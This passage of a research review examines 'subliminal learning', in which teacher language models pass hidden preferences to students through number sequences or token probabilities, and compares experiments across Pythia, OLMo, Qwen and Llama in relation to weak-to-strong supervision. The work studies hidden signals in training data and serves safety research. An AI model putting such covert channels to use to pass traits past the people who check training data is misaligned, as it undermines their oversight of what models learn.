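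A retrained copy of Pythia-160M suggests that data order, the only difference listed in the table, does not explain that large gap. Tang and colleagues trained the copy with the same initial weights, data order and nominal recipe as the original, but on different hardware. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Small numerical differences can build up over 143,000 training steps, so following the same recipe twice does not produce the same model. The large effect seems to require a teacher and student with the same pretrained weights, which is the case the algebra covers.

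In OLMo, shared initial weights had no detectable advantage. The median was 2.1 points for pairs that shared initial weights but not a corpus, and 2.5 points for pairs that shared neither. Pairs that shared a corpus but not initial weights did slightly better, at 3.4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant either. This comparison is less sensitive than the one in Pythia because it covers one animal and far fewer pairs.

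Pairs that share "neither" property still have a lot in common. The Pythia models all share one training corpus, architecture and tokenizer. The three OLMo corpora all draw heavily on web pages. Even Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so these experiments leave the tokenizer's effect largely untested.

The pairs of different sizes are the closest to a weak-to-strong experiment. When the 410-million-parameter model taught the 160-million-parameter one, a shared data order raised the average effect by about 1.2 points. When the smaller model taught the larger one, it made no significant difference. The standard weak-to-strong set-up also has a smaller model teach a larger one, so training both on text in the same order may have little effect there through this channel.

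### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write continuations of ordinary documents. At each position, the teacher gave probabilities for the next token, and the student trained to match them. The teachers had learned their preference from thousands of synthetic documents that mentioned, for instance, how fond people are of bears. The researchers excluded continuations that named an animal.

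Whether the teacher and student came from the same base model mattered much less here. Among the 160-million-parameter Pythia models, every student had a stronger preference than its control, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. Across sizes and families, the preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, with an average effect of at least 2 points. In the other four pairs, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model.

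Matching the teacher's token probabilities is less subliminal than training on lists of numbers, because the teacher gives the word "bear" a probability at every position even though the text never mentions bears. To test how much this mattered, Tang and colleagues trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 tokens for animal names. Transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but did not vanish, while transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore come from a signal that any student with a similar vocabulary could learn.

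### Is shared initialization required?

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generates only if both models start from the same weights. They asked whether the preference changes the numbers through meaningful associations, such as cats and their nine lives, or through accidental connections in the teacher's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken transfer that depends on meaning, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. On their account, the student needs the same accidental connections as the teacher to recover the preference from the numbers, and models that start from different weights don't share those connections.

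Hadley and Gultepe's experiment supports the role of accidental connections better than it supports the claim that teacher and student must start out alike. They inferred that requirement without testing it, because their teacher and student were always the same model. Their argument is also conditional, since it says the models must start out alike if training on similar data does not produce the relevant connections by itself. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does. Preferences passed through numbers between Pythia models with different initial weights, and between Pythia and OLMo, so shared initialization is not strictly required. Accidental connections can still explain why transfer is much stronger between identical models.

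Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the failures of transfer between models differently. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to shift its behaviour. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Since models represent concepts in different directions, a vector that helps to predict the numbers one model generates may not help with another's. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it better at predicting OLMo's numbers but worse at predicting Qwen's. However, two versions of OLMo 3 with different post-training each predicted the other's numbers better when steered. On this account, transfer depends on how closely two models' representations match, so weak transfer between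 separately trained models is possible.

Some of the early failures may also have been due to too little data or unsuitable training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named them in 57% to 80% of answers. Like the Pythia results, this shows an effect between different models and a far larger one when the teacher and student are the same model.

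Feng and colleagues also found that the training method can matter as much as the choice of models. With 25,800 sequences and the same Qwen model as teacher and student, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while one trained through a very small adapter named them 87% of the time. An adapter is an add-on that changes far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, which may make their students less susceptible to this kind of influence. However, more data can make up the difference, and Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with a simpler optimizer.

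How often a teacher uses each number may explain some of the transfer between separate models. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in each list with random draws that kept only these frequencies. When teacher and student were the same model, the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If similar training text leads different models to associate the same numbers with the same animals, a student from another family could pick up part of the preference from the frequencies. Tang and colleagues did not run this test between separate models, so the explanation remains a guess.

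### From animal preferences to wrong labels

Tang and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their results might not hold for a weak supervisor's errors, which depend on the question, so a student has to learn when to make them. There is some evidence that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, and students improved at counting after training only on its answers to ordinary instructions. However, they tested transfer between Qwen and Llama only with a preference for cats.

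A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student, which would make inherited errors harder to count. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's preference changed a student's probabilities for 30 related answers. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. They always built teacher and student from the same model. If errors behave similarly, a student might inherit its supervisor's bias in an altered form that causes errors on different questions, and a count of repeated errors would miss them.

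The labels in weak-to-strong training also leave less room for a hidden signal. Ten numbers between 0 and 999 can carry about 100 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. The probabilities that Burns and colleagues used as labels carry somewhat more. Even labels with this little information may still carry a hidden signal, since Li and colleagues cite research that found subliminal signals in preference labels, which only mark one of two replies as better.

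Model size is the most important difference. A weak supervisor is normally smaller than its student, so their weight matrices have different shapes and they cannot share initial weights. The algebra for identical starting weights and the effects of 35.3 and 9.6 points therefore do not apply. The row for different sizes is the better guide, with a median of 1.9 points in the 18% of runs where transfer was clear. The strongest Pythia results between different models also often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability. A pruned model such as Llama 3.2 3B is a partial exception because it starts from some of a larger model's trained weights, but the mixed-family comparison showed no sign of extra copying from it.

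Tang and colleagues did not choose teachers that were worse than their students at a task, but they came closest when they used versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining. Teachers from 2,000 steps passed a preference for bears to students from 8,000 steps or later, although later teachers passed almost nothing to students from 2,000 steps. In experiments with numbers, teachers from 85,000 steps had more effect on later versions of Pythia-160M than on the 85,000-step version. A less trained teacher can therefore influence a more trained student, and a weak result between two models may mean only that one of them is a poor teacher or a poor student.

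Saved versions like these would also allow a weak-to-strong test with shared initial weights. An early version of a model could label a task for its final version, and an equally accurate early version from a run with different initial weights could label the same task for the same student. Since the two runs would share the same size, corpus, architecture and tokenizer, any difference in the errors that the student repeats would come from the initial weights and the training they led to.
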